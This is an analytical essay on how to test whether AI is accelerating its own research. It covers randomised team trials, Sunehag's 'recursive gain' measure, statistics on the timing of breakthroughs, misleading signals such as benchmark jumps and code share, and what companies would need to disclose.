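Ordinary company data can't easily show whether researchers or compute limit progress, because successful teams tend to get more of both. Ho and Whitfill suggested giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues proposed randomising labour as well.

In the simplest version, some teams keep their usual resources, some get twice the researchers, some get twice the compute, and some get both increases. Suppose extra researchers alone raise progress by 20% and extra compute alone raises it by 30%. If these effects were independent, the two together would raise progress by 56% (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). If progress instead doubles when teams get both, a shortage of each input was limiting the gains from the other. This would weaken premise 4, because the number of experiments that could be run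 would soon limit what cheap AI labour could add.

Cunningham and colleagues admit that the full experiment would be expensive. A cheaper version would add AI agents instead of human researchers. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be quick to collect, but they would be guesses by people who have probably never managed such a change.

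Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of more capable models. A company could give half of its teams a new model a few months before the rest. Suppose the new model scores five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the teams with the new model make 30% more progress than the others, each point adds about 5%. To reach the threshold of 15% per point from the earlier calibration, they would have to make twice as much progress as the others. The trial might underestimate the effect, because the other teams would benefit from discoveries made with the new model.

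### Whether the next improvement takes less work

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives a more exact test of the recursive step in premise 5. A system shows positive recursive gain if the successor it helps build needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or makes a bigger one with the same resources. Recursive improvement requires such gains generation after generation, measured with the same evaluation and rule for counting work.

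The evaluation compares each new system with the one that produced it. A successor may easily reach a target that was hard for its predecessor, but it may not be able to improve on itself as easily.

Sunehag counts human and machine work separately because one can rise while the other falls. Suppose each of three successive systems makes training 20% more efficient than it was for the previous one. The company has 40 researcher-hours and 20,000 chip-hours each week, and people and chips can always work at the same time.

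| Improvement | Researcher-hours | Chip-hours | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 100,000 | 10 weeks |
| Second | 200 | 160,000 | 8 weeks |
| Third | 100 | 256,000 | 12.8 weeks |

Improvements can arrive faster even while each one needs more computation than the last. Suppose the pace of the first improvement is limited by how quickly people can work. If the second needs half as much human work, it arrives sooner, even though it takes 60% more computation. By the third, the supply of chips is the limit, and progress slows. Someone who looked only at when the first two improvements arrived would see acceleration. A company that bought enough chips could keep shortening the wait between improvements, but the computation needed for each one would still be rising.

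If AI systems did all the work on a fixed stock of chips that were always busy, the time each improvement took would be proportional to the computation it used. Self-sustaining acceleration would then require comparable improvements to take less and less computation, including the computation used in experiments. Recursive gain is therefore a good test of premise 5, as long as researchers can agree on which improvements are comparable.

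### What three discoveries could show

A single breakthrough, however large, can't confirm premise 5. Suppose three new paradigms, each making training ten times as efficient, arrive after waits of 24, 16 and 11 months. Each wait is about a third shorter than the one before, and if the pattern continued, the next would last about seven months. In a second case, the waits are 24, 24 and 30 months. The two cases look identical at month 24, when each has had only its first breakthrough.

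Even after all three discoveries, the evidence would be weak, because luck affects when a discovery comes. If the chance of a discovery stayed the same every month, the three waits would get steadily shorter one time in six, because all six possible orders would be equally likely. And if the average wait did shrink by a third each time, the third wait would still be longer than the first about 31% of the time.

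We can also compare how well the two explanations fit the data. In one, the average wait between discoveries stays constant, while in the other it falls by a third after each discovery. Using the starting average that best fits the data for each explanation, waits of 24, 16 and 11 months are only about 1.2 times as probable under the accelerating explanation as under the constant one. Waits of 24, 24 and 30 months are about 1.3 times as probable under the constant explanation. These ratios would be larger if discoveries came more regularly than this simple model assumes.

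If research effort tripled every year, the discovery after the 11-month wait would have taken more than eight times as much effort as the first. That would support premise 5 if better AI systems supplied the added effort on the same chips, because the loop would then be working. If the added effort came from outside the loop, through hiring people and buying chips, the dates would be weak evidence about the loop.

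The size of each discovery matters too. If the three gains had been tenfold, threefold and 1.5-fold instead, efficiency would have grown by an average of about 10% a month over the first wait, 7% over the second and under 4% over the third. Progress would have slowed even though the discoveries came closer together. Researchers therefore need to decide what counts as a discovery before they see the dates.

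Smaller improvements are far more frequent and would give better statistics. But most occur within one paradigm, so they can't show whether the next paradigm will come sooner.

### Signals that mislead

A jump in a benchmark score may come from a larger training run, test questions that leaked into the training text, or better software around the model. Even a real gain in efficiency may not raise the best achievable score. Chan and colleagues give the example of a test on which scoring 50% takes fewer resources every year, while the best score stays at 75%.

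The share of code that AI writes has a different weakness, since code is only one part of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged by August, when the company didn't yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. The volume of code is no better as a measure. Sunehag cites a count of 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. This count doesn't show how many of those changes made a better model possible.

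Progress can also accelerate without much change in measures of automation. Automating the last task that depends on people, such as choosing research directions, might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measured share of automated work. The number of researchers companies employ is also an ambiguous sign of automation. Chan and colleagues expect human researchers to become more valuable until automation is complete, so companies might keep hiring until shortly before they need far fewer people.

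Self-reported uplift can be too high or too low. Staff may overestimate how much a new tool helps because it is exciting, then underestimate it once they take the tool for granted. They may also leave out a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as their job.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a staff survey to help argue that its models posed very little risk from automating research. METR found that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which takes into account corrections it expected Anthropic to make, does not criticize how the evidence is presented. It still objects that the argument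 overlooks how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can run the architecture comparisons and the team trials at modest scale, but most of the evidence on premise 5 is inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures they think companies could feasibly share, including the training compute of models released since 2024, efficiency gains measured at several scales, and the split of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public data on that split.

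Total spending would help measure research effort only if it were adjusted with a suitable price index. If a company's research budget doubles while the average price of its inputs falls by 20%, its real research effort is 2.5 times as large. No existing index fits AI research, where chip prices fall quickly and wages do not, so companies would have to build one.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate the division of compute between activities as highly sensitive, and note that many companies stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. They suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals. These totals could show a general acceleration but not its cause, because they would combine data from companies that had found a new architecture with data from those that hadn't. Companies might also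 report inaccurate figures, for instance understating automation to avoid regulation, so independent auditors would need to check them.

Anyone using these figures should also decide in advance which values would change their mind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises Chan and colleagues' metrics for lacking a clear point at which automation becomes excessive. That criticism concerns safety limits, but forecasts need thresholds too. The feedback loop has a natural threshold, a strength of 1 with outside inputs held fixed. Before collecting data, researchers would have to choose thresholds for the share of major designs that AI systems originate and for the margin by which joint teams win. Many of these measures also lag behind events, so the change may be well under way before they cross a threshold.
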